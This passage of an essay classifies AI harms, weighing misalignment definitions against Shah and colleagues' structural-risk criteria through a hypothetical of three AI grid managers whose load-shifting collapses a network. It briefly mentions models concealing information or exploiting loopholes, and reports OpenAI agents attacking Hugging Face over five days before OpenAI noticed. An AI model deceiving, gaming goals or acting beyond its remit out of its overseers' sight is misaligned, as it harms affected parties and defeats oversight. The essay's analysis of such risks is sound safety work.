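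One could also define misalignment without mentioning knowledge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory article from a Washington think tank, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. One of its examples is a model that recommends walking to a car wash to avoid traffic. By this definition, all five versions count as misalignment, even version D. But the article also separates ordinary errors from cases in which a model conceals information or exploits a loophole to reach a goal. That distinction sorts cases much as the knowledge criterion does, so it raises the same question about which component had the goal.

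### Harm that unfolds in days

Harm that no component foresaw counts as a structural risk, in Shah and colleagues' sense, only if it meets two conditions. In their summary, they require that no change to one person or one system would have stopped the harm. In their fuller discussion, they add that the cause must last long enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. A mistake, by contrast, must come from a sequence of outputs so short that the wider circumstances hardly change.

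Some harms fit neither category clearly. Imagine that three companies' AI systems manage neighbouring power grids during a heatwave. Each system keeps its own lines within their limits by pushing excess power onto the others, and the others respond. After three days, the network fails. No system foresaw this, and a safety check in any one of them would only have sent more power to the other two. The failure is hard to call a mistake, because three days of moves and countermoves is not a short sequence of outputs. It is not a structural risk by the fuller description either, because three days does not clearly leave plenty of time to counteract the cause.

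This gap does not contradict Shah and colleagues' scheme, because they do not claim that their four areas cover everything. But AI agents can make the gap much more important, because they can do in days what would take an organisation of people months. The time available also depends on who is watching. OpenAI's agents took five days to go from rebuilding their message board to the end of their attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not make the connection until a week later.

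It would be better to drop the condition about time and keep the one about prevention. The power failure would then be a structural risk, however quickly it happened, because no single change would have stopped it. Version C would still be a mistake, since one safety check would have prevented it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that detecting and containing failures that build up across many agents will take measures that no single party can carry out. For the three power companies, those measures might be a shared record of planned loads and an agreed limit on how much power each system may push onto its neighbours.
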